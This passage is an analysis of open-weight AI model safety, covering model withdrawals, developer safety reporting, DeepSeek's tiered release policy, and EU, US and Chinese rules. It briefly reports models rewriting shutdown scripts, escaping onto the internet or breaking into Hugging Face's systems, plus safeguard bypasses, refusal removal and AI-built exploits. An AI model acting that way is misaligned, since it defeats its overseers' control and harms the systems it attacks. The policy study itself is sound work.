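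The developers also withdrew the models only from their own pages on Hugging Face, and copies of WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and VibeVoice all appeared elsewhere on the hub. If Hugging Face had removed those copies too, people would have had to search less familiar sites, and some would have given up. These cases therefore show only the effects of a weak form of withdrawal, in which the hub leaves up other copies of a model after the developer removes its own.

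These cases may also make withdrawal look less effective than it usually is. WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had enthusiastic users who wanted to preserve them. When a developer deletes an obscure model, perhaps nobody uploads it again, so journalists don't report on it.

Like a fix, a withdrawal is more effective against accidents than against misuse. It works best when it comes early, because fewer honest users will have downloaded the faulty model and need to be warned. People had two years to build products and derivatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5 before it was withdrawn, compared with a few hours for WizardLM-2. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar distinction about models without safeguards in Stokel-Walker's article. He says determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a popular hub offers the resulting model to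 everyone.

Runway deleted its whole page. It could have removed only the weights and left a notice about the training data. A forum user who mistook the error message for a licence problem would then have learned why the model was gone before going to a copy of it.

### Safer successors

The UK AI Security Institute also suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one, but this depends on whether people want to switch. VibeVoice-Realtime is safer largely because users cannot give it any voice they like. Microsoft could not take that ability away from fraudsters without also taking it from honest users who wanted it, such as podcasters. It also shortened the recordings the model can make.

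Comfy-Org's archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 recorded 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, long after newer image generators had overtaken the model. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems or from people maintaining old products. Comfy-Org keeps the archive partly so that developers can test their software with older models. Other users may have preferred the model because its developers had filtered it only lightly, and safety improvements in a successor would give them a reason to keep using it.

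Replacement seems more promising when the fault is one nobody wants, such as Gemma's invented news articles. A version that fabricated less and was otherwise the same would suit almost every honest user. Hosting companies could also move many people to a corrected version at once. OctoAI's practice of keeping one name and changing the model behind it made WizardLM-2 harder to trace, but it would have let the company make that switch without any work by its customers.

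The replacement can come from another developer. WizardLM-2 was Microsoft's fine-tuned version of a model by the French company Mistral, and Mistral released its own fine-tuned version in the same week. OctoAI prepared to offer Mistral's version within hours. Microsoft never re-released WizardLM-2, but users who wanted a good model of that kind had an alternative almost immediately.

Hubs already hold much of the information needed to measure such moves. They could compare monthly downloads of a successor with those of the old model and its known copies, and count the new derivatives that list each as their parent. These counts would miss some use of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Hugging Face does not track downloads of the Comfy-Org archive.

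### Flaws that nobody reported

The few well-known cases cannot be used to estimate how often open models have serious flaws, because each became public through an unusual event. A senator complained about Gemma, and a university published a report about LAION. Runway's removal would have looked routine if reporters had not already been following the dataset. Developers may often have replaced faulty files without saying why, and other flaws may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

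A published warning does not guarantee a correction. On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards. Researchers at Epoch AI used the model to attack Firefox releases from mid-September to late October and met no refusals or other safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, which may have made refusals less likely. But Z.ai could have tightened the filters on its own service without changing downloaded copies of the model.

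The harm done by leftover copies is even harder to establish. WizardLM-2 may have been no more toxic than its competitors, in which case the remaining copies did little damage. There is good evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been used harmfully, but an abusive image does not normally show whether its maker downloaded the model from Runway in 2023 or from a copy in 2025. A more complete withdrawal might have prevented harm only in the second case. Microsoft did not publish the number of VibeVoice abuses that preceded the removal, so there is no baseline for later abuses.

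### Published fixes and slow updates

Epoch AI's Firefox experiments also measured the danger of slow updates in ordinary software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) use "patch gap" to mean the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to exploit this gap.

The team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before each attack became cheap. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after comparable spending. Even so, Ament and colleagues think that weekly updates, which both browsers now issue, may be too slow. They advise software makers to keep each fix private until it is ready to ship and then to distribute it faster.

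By that standard, the 89 days between VibeVoice's withdrawal and its successor are a long time. Slow updates matter most when outsiders can attack the people who run a model. Suppose a company's public chatbot runs on downloaded weights, and a certain phrase makes it reveal customers' details. If the model's developer describes the flaw when it publishes new weights, an attacker can try the phrase on every chatbot that still uses the old ones. A company that has not switched to the new weights is then exposed, much as a Firefox user who has not updated is.

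The comparison does not apply to misusers, who can decline the update. The experiments also did not involve fixes to models. GLM-5.3 worked from changes to readable code, and it is unknown whether an AI could compare two sets of weights and identify which failure the developer had fixed.

Developers of open models would also find it harder to follow the advice about secrecy, because they cannot see when most users have updated. Microsoft's vague notice about VibeVoice gave no instructions to people who might misuse the model, but it also left honest users unable to judge whether their own products were at risk.

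## What developers report and promise about open releases

People who download a model depend on its developer's documents to learn what the developer tested, what it kept out of the training data and what it will do if a fault appears later. Model cards and technical reports describe an existing model, and release policies set out the requirements a model must meet before the developer publishes its weights.

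### What developers write about their models

Casper and colleagues read the documents of widely used open models to see which safeguards developers had reported. Using Hugging Face's figures from 15 October 2025, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads, among those that had released a general-purpose model that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each. When several sizes of a model shared one report, as with Alibaba's Qwen3, they treated the family as one model.

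They looked for five safeguards: selecting training data for safety, training a model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing it after release. They graded how much each developer had written about each, from nothing to a whole section or paper. Data selection was the only safeguard that more than one of the ten developers mentioned.

| Reporting on data selection for safety | Model families |
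|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep (LG), Llada-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

Across ten model families and five safeguards, developers had written something for seven of the fifty possible entries. Only OpenAI reported tests of a tampered model, in its separate paper on gpt-oss. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing a model.

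Casper and colleagues also list six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The reports on FLUX and Wan had a few sentences about safety in the training data. The other four had nothing on any of the five safeguards. These included Stable Diffusion 1.x, the family that includes the version Runway withdrew in 2024.

Six out of ten is a generous count for data selection because some of the passages describe safety training at a later stage, whereas researchers found lasting protection in experiments that filtered the original training text. Casper and colleagues also graded how much developers reported rather than the substance of the reports, so a long section about a weak filter could score well.

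In other ways the review may understate what developers do, and Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. DeepSeek-R1 has no entry for any of the five safeguards. Yet Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its systems for frontier risks without publishing the results, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper's report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. Some developers also publish separate filter models, such as IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The review left these out because anyone running the main model can switch the filter off.

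Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without documenting it, or effective methods don't exist yet. The third reason is a good explanation for the lack of reporting on tamper-resistant training, since most published defences failed when outsiders attacked them. It doesn't explain the missing tampering tests well, because OpenAI showed in 2025 that a developer can run such tests, and Casper and colleagues note that some tampering attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The other nine developers probably either didn't run the tests or didn't publish them.

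A larger and later review from the research organisation RAND is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It argues that developers designed most existing evaluation practices for closed models, so these practices miss risks specific to open weights. The paper proposes evaluation approaches suited to those risks and checks 37 families of open models, released from 2025 to April 2026, against four criteria (PE1 to PE4). One family met all four, and most met none.

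The two reviews reach similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both and the periods they cover overlap. They also used different criteria, so comparing their results cannot show whether developers improved between October 2025 and April 2026. Still, the RAND result makes it unlikely that Casper and colleagues happened to choose ten developers that reported unusually little.

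### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks from its models, including when it will and will not publish weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that the document has been described as China's first such policy written specifically for open-weight releases.

The policy's current status is uncertain. A day after publication, the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's Transparency Center, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies saved by users. The report gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, started revising it or moved the file.

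DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own website and API and whether to publish its weights, so approval for hosting does not count as approval for download. It assesses four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as making weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large populations or important decision-makers.
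- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that, in each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The answer to the last question can differ between the hosted and downloaded copies of the same model, so DeepSeek repeats the tests without its service-layer safeguards before it publishes weights.

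It then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. A model's overall ranking does not affect these levels, so one that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at hacking would get a high level for cyberattacks.

| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
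|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | A red-line analysis, strict use of safeguards, tests without service-layer protection, consideration of a phased release, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and committee approval |

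DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of danger it means to stay below, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed account of the policy, adds that at L2 the company should prefer safeguards that still work after release. Filtered training data would qualify, unlike an output filter. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

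DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts attend only when the company sees a need to invite them. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a product team to soften a bad result. But the people who make the final decision still work for a company that may want to release the model.

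DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. There is no published figure for what counts as a sufficient margin below a red line, and 程 lists this among the policy's unsolved problems. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same L3 model without either breaking the rules.

### Filters switched off and refusals trained away

Testing a model without service-layer safeguards is better than testing only the hosted product. In Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model rewrote shutdown scripts more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails as with them.

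But switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and someone misusing the model can remove those too. Neither 赵 nor 程 reports that DeepSeek plans to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes before testing it. This could matter because, in the gpt-oss tests, the released model's refusals hid much of what it could do in biology. A test with only the filters removed would have missed that ability.

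DeepSeek could close this gap within its own rules. What a model can do is a separate question from what it tends to do, so the evaluators could train the refusals away when they measure ability. It is unclear whether they will, and readers of a model card that reported only the "guardrail-free" score would not know how the model tends to behave.

### Options for a phased release

At L2, DeepSeek promises only to consider a phased release. The simplest version is to host a model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro after 12 days. During that time, a developer can see what people try to do with the model and fix faults while it still controls every copy. Twelve days is short for this purpose, since someone who plans to misuse the model and knows the publication date can wait.

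A developer can also let a small group try the model, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial would normally not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse before it releases the weights.

They also discuss intermediate forms in which users hold part of the model or a locked version of it:

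- **Split deployment.** Users run some of the model's layers on their own machines, and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The two sides have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers.
- **Hardware locking.** The model runs only on approved secure chips. Many smaller developers cannot afford the specialised equipment.
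- **Encrypted models.** Users hold an encrypted copy and need the developer to encrypt each input for it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion.

None of these is ready for a leading model, so for now a "phased" release will usually mean that the developer hosts the model before releasing its weights. This also partly explains why Casper and colleagues found developers silent on staged release, though a developer could easily have written a sentence about a trial period.

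### Release rules at other companies

OpenAI judged its modified gpt-oss against a fixed limit, the company's "High" risk level. That level depends on what a model can help people do, and does not rise when a competitor releases a stronger model. OpenAI also applied a relative limit by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI described how it controls risk from training to deployment and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Those measures concern models on OpenAI's own computers and do not by themselves determine when it would publish another set of weights.

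Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead of setting a public limit for the model. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent also recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. A reduction is useful, but without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell how much is enough or what result would have stopped the release.

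Google's report on Gemma 3 has a few sentences about safe training data and nothing on the other four safeguards in the review by Casper and colleagues. Their sample contains no models from Meta or Mistral. They read documents about individual models and did not survey company-wide policies, so a gap in their review does not mean that the developer has no release rule. The review does show that someone who reads only a model's own report will usually learn nothing about the rule that led to the model's release.

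### A model between the open and closed frontiers

A hypothetical new model scores 66 for hacking ability on an invented scale, above the strongest open model (60) but below the best hosted model (80). In the other three risk areas, it is weaker than existing open models.

DeepSeek would classify the model as L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. The L2 result alone would trigger a red-line analysis and require the committee's approval. DeepSeek could offer the model on its own service while it considered whether to release the weights, because hosting needs a separate decision. If the analysis supported release and the committee approved, DeepSeek could publish the weights with a model card explaining why.

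If OpenAI took the same approach as it did with gpt-oss, it would first train the model specifically for hacking, which might raise its score from 66 to 72, and then judge whether that version, rather than the original, reached the High level. Suppose, as a simplification, that High begins at 75. The modified model falls short, which supports publication even though it is far ahead of other open models. If High begins at 70, the same model is over the limit, and a hosted competitor's score of 80 does not make it less dangerous.

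A developer following Moonshot's example would remove hacking material from the training data. If this lowered the hypothetical model's score by about a tenth, as in Moonshot's own test, the score would fall from 66 to 59.

Under DeepSeek's rules, that small change would move the model to L1, because at 59 it is just below the strongest open model. It would then no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. But a one-point gap could easily come from the choice of test, and an attacker might recover more than that with a little fine-tuning. A sensible evaluator would therefore treat a model this close to the boundary as L2, even though a developer might welcome L1 as a reward for making the model safer.

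### Thresholds that rise with each release

DeepSeek's boundary between L1 and L2 is the ability of the strongest open model, so it rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger one. If the boundary is 60 and a new open model scores 66, the boundary moves to 66. A competitor's model that scores 64 would then be L1 instead of L2, although its ability hasn't changed. The boundary would rarely move down, because published weights remain available after their developer withdraws them.

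A good argument for this is that if criminals can already download a model that scores 66, withholding one that scores 64 does little to stop them and deprives honest users of a model they could have studied or run privately. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. If every attacker used the strongest open model available, publishing a weaker one would add no harm. This approach also lets DeepSeek spend its evaluators' time on the releases that would give attackers something new.

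Many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that open models allow 100 successful attacks a year and that each new release raises the number by 10%. After three releases, there are 133 attacks a year, a rise of a third, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only a tenth. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning after testing gpt-oss.

DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. According to 程, its evaluators must record a model's cumulative and marginal contributions to a risk, along with the severity, likelihood and sources of uncertainty. From L2 upwards, they also compare the model with red lines, which should not move when a competitor publishes. These checks could stop a series of small increases in risk if the committee acts on the results.

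L1 has less protection. Suppose the red line for hacking is 75 and a company with no red-line policy publishes a model that scores 78. DeepSeek could then classify a model of its own that scores 76 as L1 and skip the red-line analysis, even though the model is above the red line. The ordinary assessment would still apply, and DeepSeek has said it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the most careful checks would become optional just when open models had become dangerous. Requiring a red-line analysis for any model near a red line, whatever its level, would fix this.

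The marginal argument also depends on attackers using the strongest model, and many will not. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs terabytes of memory. A model that is slightly worse at hacking but runs on a gaming computer would be L1, yet it would reach people who cannot afford the hardware for the larger model and would rather not send their requests to a hosting company. Price, language and weak refusals can also lead attackers to choose a weaker model. Comparing ability alone leaves out these factors, so evaluators would have to compare models of similar size and cost as well.

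The L3 boundary follows the leading models that companies offer through controlled services, so it moves up when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model and stays put when they hold back. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. If delays like this slow the leading hosted models while DeepSeek keeps improving, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner and face its strictest rule. If the hosted models improve quickly, DeepSeek's models could become far more dangerous and still be L2.

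Relative limits are easier for outsiders to check than a fixed level such as High. An outsider can run the same hacking test on a new DeepSeek model and on the strongest older one to see which does better. Deciding whether a model gives criminals "meaningful" help takes more judgement. A policy could use the relative limit to decide which models get close attention and the fixed one to decide which are too dangerous to publish.

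### Promises about the period after release

DeepSeek's promises about the period before release are fairly detailed. Its promises about the period after release are less detailed, and some cover only its own service or its next model. The table matches the promises described by 程 and 观察者网 to the steps of the maintenance cycle.

| Promise | Step | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow news and research about published models | Detect | Publish a flaw and see whether DeepSeek responds; its internal monitoring is not visible |
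| Accept reports through published contacts | Detect | Send a report and record when and how the company replies |
| Trace the cause when safety results fall or change unexpectedly | Diagnose | Look for an explanation in a later model card or report |
| Adjust training data, training methods or detection | Fix | Run the same test on the old and new versions |
| Assess major new versions | Confirm, in the laboratory only | Look for the assessment in the new version's model card |

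Neither account mentions a promise to warn people who downloaded a faulty version, contact the makers of derivatives, withdraw the old files or publish a correction within a set time. DeepSeek could not force anyone to update, but it could do all of these things, and it could put a warning on its own model page in an afternoon.

DeepSeek also does not report whether users switch to corrected versions of its models. It could ask the main hosting companies how much traffic still goes to an old version, or publish monthly downloads of the old and new files. Without such figures, it could release a sound correction and never know whether honest users had adopted it.

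DeepSeek also says that its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms it has identified. But it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, whose standard text lists no forbidden uses. Any such limits would have to come from a separate document, which people who download a copy from someone else may never see.

DeepSeek promises to use the model card for each general-purpose model to confirm that it carried out the assessment, list the risk areas covered, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain its decision. This is the most useful promise for outsiders because anyone can check whether the card includes this information. Researchers can also repeat the tests on the downloaded weights.

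If DeepSeek had published such a card for R1, it would have filled some of the blanks in the review by Casper and colleagues, including data selection. It might still have left the entry for tampering tests empty, because switching off filters is not tampering. It might also not have included a watermark or any other way to trace derivatives.

The most important decisions will be the hardest for outsiders to check. At L3, DeepSeek has to document the safety margin only internally, and it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders could see that the committee had approved the release, but not how close the decision had been. DeepSeek could give a regulator or an independent evaluator confidential access to the analysis without publishing details useful to attackers.

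Researchers who want to check such claims also need to know that they will not be punished for it. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test a model in good faith. Some have terms that obstruct such testing, while others take part in programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. A safe harbour would place little burden on a developer and would make the promise to accept reports more credible.

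刘 doubts that companies will keep rules they wrote for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet had to make that choice in public under this policy. Its next model card will be the first evidence of whether it follows the rules, and a model that it hosted but declined to publish would be stronger evidence. DeepSeek can change or abandon the rules at any time unless a law, contract or licence obliges it to keep them.

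## What laws, standards and licences require of open models

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed binding rules on open-weight models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. California has a narrower law for developers of the largest models. The US federal government's review of new models is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. China is rewriting its rules on exporting AI technology. Most of the rest is guidance, licences and technical standards that a developer can ignore.

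The AI Act's duties fall mainly on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that the provider is normally whoever develops the model and first makes it available in the EU, even from abroad and free of charge. If a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer, not the hub, is the provider.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has systemic risk, and can also designate models trained with fewer. The table compares the binding rules by task.

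| Task | Who has to do what | Can it be done once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining openness | EU: providers who want the open-source exemption must meet its conditions | Yes, anyone can read the licence and check the files |
| Testing before release | EU: providers of systemic-risk models must test them. California: large developers must publish their approach and results | Too late to prevent the release, though anyone can repeat the tests |
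| Documentation | EU: all providers, with an exemption for most open-source models | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | EU: providers of systemic-risk models | In part, since private copies remain out of sight |
| Responsibility for derivatives | EU: modifiers who make a very large change become providers | Yes for known companies, rarely for anonymous uploaders |
| Incident reporting | EU: providers of systemic-risk models. California: developers of the largest models | Only for incidents the developer hears about |
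| Withdrawal | EU: providers, if the Commission requests it | The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot retrieve copies |

Providers of new models have had these EU duties since August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Those rules mostly concern the companies that build and use applications.

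### Definitions of openness

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying it to companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and can't charge for it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research use and licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a limit, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, so Llama would not qualify even though its weights are open.

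The Commission allows providers to take some safety measures without losing the exemption. They can verify users before they download a model, and can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and do not discriminate.

The main justification for the exemption is that public weights, along with information on the model's design and use, already provide a high level of transparency. This argument is weak for repair, because the exempted documents include the developer's testing process and results, which a hosting company would want when diagnosing a fault and could not learn from the weights. The Commission kept the training-data summary compulsory partly for a similar reason, that an open release may reveal little about the data.

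In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers published a shared vocabulary that replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with four tiers: open source AI with open data, open source AI, open weights AI and weights available AI. The month before, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk had surveyed 68 models. TechTarget reports that of the 40 that were not closed, half were open weights AI and half were weights available AI, so none reached the top two tiers. The vocabulary helps a buyer understand what a developer has shared, but it does not cover whether anyone tested the model.

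### Testing under EU law

A developer that expects to cross the 10^25 threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to lift the classification. This rule is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

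Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. Signatories commit to deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to sending the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before releasing it. The code stands in for a formal European technical standard that the Act anticipates. No such standard had replaced it when the Commission updated its text in July 2026.

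In its FAQ, the Commission does not specify that developers of open models must run adversarial tests on modified copies. The gpt-oss tests showed that testing only the released version in this way would have missed much of what the model could do in biology.

The classification can also change over time, because the Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of capability. A developer whose model uses more than 10^25 operations but has fallen behind its rivals could ask to be released from the extra duties. DeepSeek's levels can also shift over time, which is a weakness in both systems.

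### American reviews and proposals

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them, because it did not think the evidence justified restrictions. President Biden had commissioned the advice in an executive order that also set reporting requirements for advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

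The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary guidance on misuse in 2024 and issued a revised draft in January 2025. It advised developers to assess the risk before making weights widely available, since they have few ways to limit a model's spread afterwards.

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a review of the most advanced models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The exemption followed a campaign by Nvidia and others against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models.

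In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this campaign "overshot its mark", because opposing a ban on open models does not require exempting them from review. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason to exempt the open version from government review if the closed one needed it.

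Critics object that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. That comparison overstates the similarity, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and close the customer's account. A better reply is that reviewers can test what the model does without its safeguards, which is what a government would most need to know before the model is published.

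California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their own framework.

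SB 53 can therefore make a company's promise legally binding. But the company decides what to promise, and the law does not set a level of risk at which weights must stay private. A company with a lenient framework could follow it fully and still publish a dangerous model.

### Export permits and guidance in China

China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The restrictions would also cover models with more than two trillion weights, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

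The proposal exempts technology that is already open source from its controls and would give future open-source releases automatic permits, which the ministry says would be issued more or less on filing. Permits issued that quickly would not involve a safety test, but they would give the government a record of each release and a procedure it could tighten later.

Public consultation ended on 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale to one foreign company much better than the release of a file that anyone can download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion weights, nineteen days after the announcement, so the new procedure had not stopped very large releases.

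The Chinese government officially supports openness, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for more open source and also for AI to remain secure and controllable.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public. An operator that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. This comes close to a legal duty to carry out the maintenance cycle, but it applies to whoever runs the service, and a Chinese developer has no such control over copies of its model that others run abroad.

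Two Chinese frameworks offer advice about the models themselves. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee revised in 2025, covers the risk that flaws in an open model will pass to models built on it. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the source of DeepSeek's red lines and adds yellow lines as early warnings. Both frameworks are voluntary, but DeepSeek's policy shows that such advice can influence a company.

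### Monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through its use by others. Providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing and reducing those models' risks throughout that period. This is demanding but possible when the provider hosts the model. The duty also covers open models, although providers lose most of the means to fulfil it once they release the weights.

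According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code of Practice acknowledges that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor, and it encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Signatories also commit to monitoring their models after release. The code's security duties are easier to apply to open models, since the commitment to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them.

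It is reasonable for developers to put more effort into the period before release, but they should still do the monitoring that remains possible afterwards, such as testing popular derivatives and asking hosting companies for usage figures. A regulator could reasonably expect such monitoring from a company that has the resources to train a model using 10^25 operations.

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU AI Office without undue delay. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, and a developer of open weights may never learn of it.

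Regulators can be late to learn of incidents even when the models are closed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts how OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. OpenAI had records of what its models did, but the developer of a downloaded model would have had none.

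Companies that host other developers' models know more about how those models are used than the developers do, because the requests pass through their machines. But a host that only runs a model someone else has published probably does not count as its provider under the Commission's guidelines. The duty to report then stays with the developer, even though the evidence is in the host's logs. Extending the duty to large hosts would be one of the simpler ways to improve detection.

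The AI Office has opened channels that partly make up for this. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with providers can disclose violations in confidence. Complaints suit open models well because a user who notices a fault can report it without the developer's help.

### The one-third test for derivatives

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission applies this rule only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

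Hardly any modification comes close. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with 305 million. For a given model, computing rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.06% of the original amount. It would have needed to be around 600 times larger to reach a third. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly can take even less. (The experimental models were too small for the Act's general-purpose rules, but the proportions would be similar for larger ones.)

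A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead compares the compute used for the modification with a third of a legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The test therefore measures the compute used for a modification, although the stated principle is about the modification's effect. An edit that uses little compute but removes every refusal could change a model's systemic risk a great deal. The word "indicative" leaves the Commission free to treat whoever makes such an edit as a provider anyway, but its FAQ describes the one-third test as if it settled the question. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

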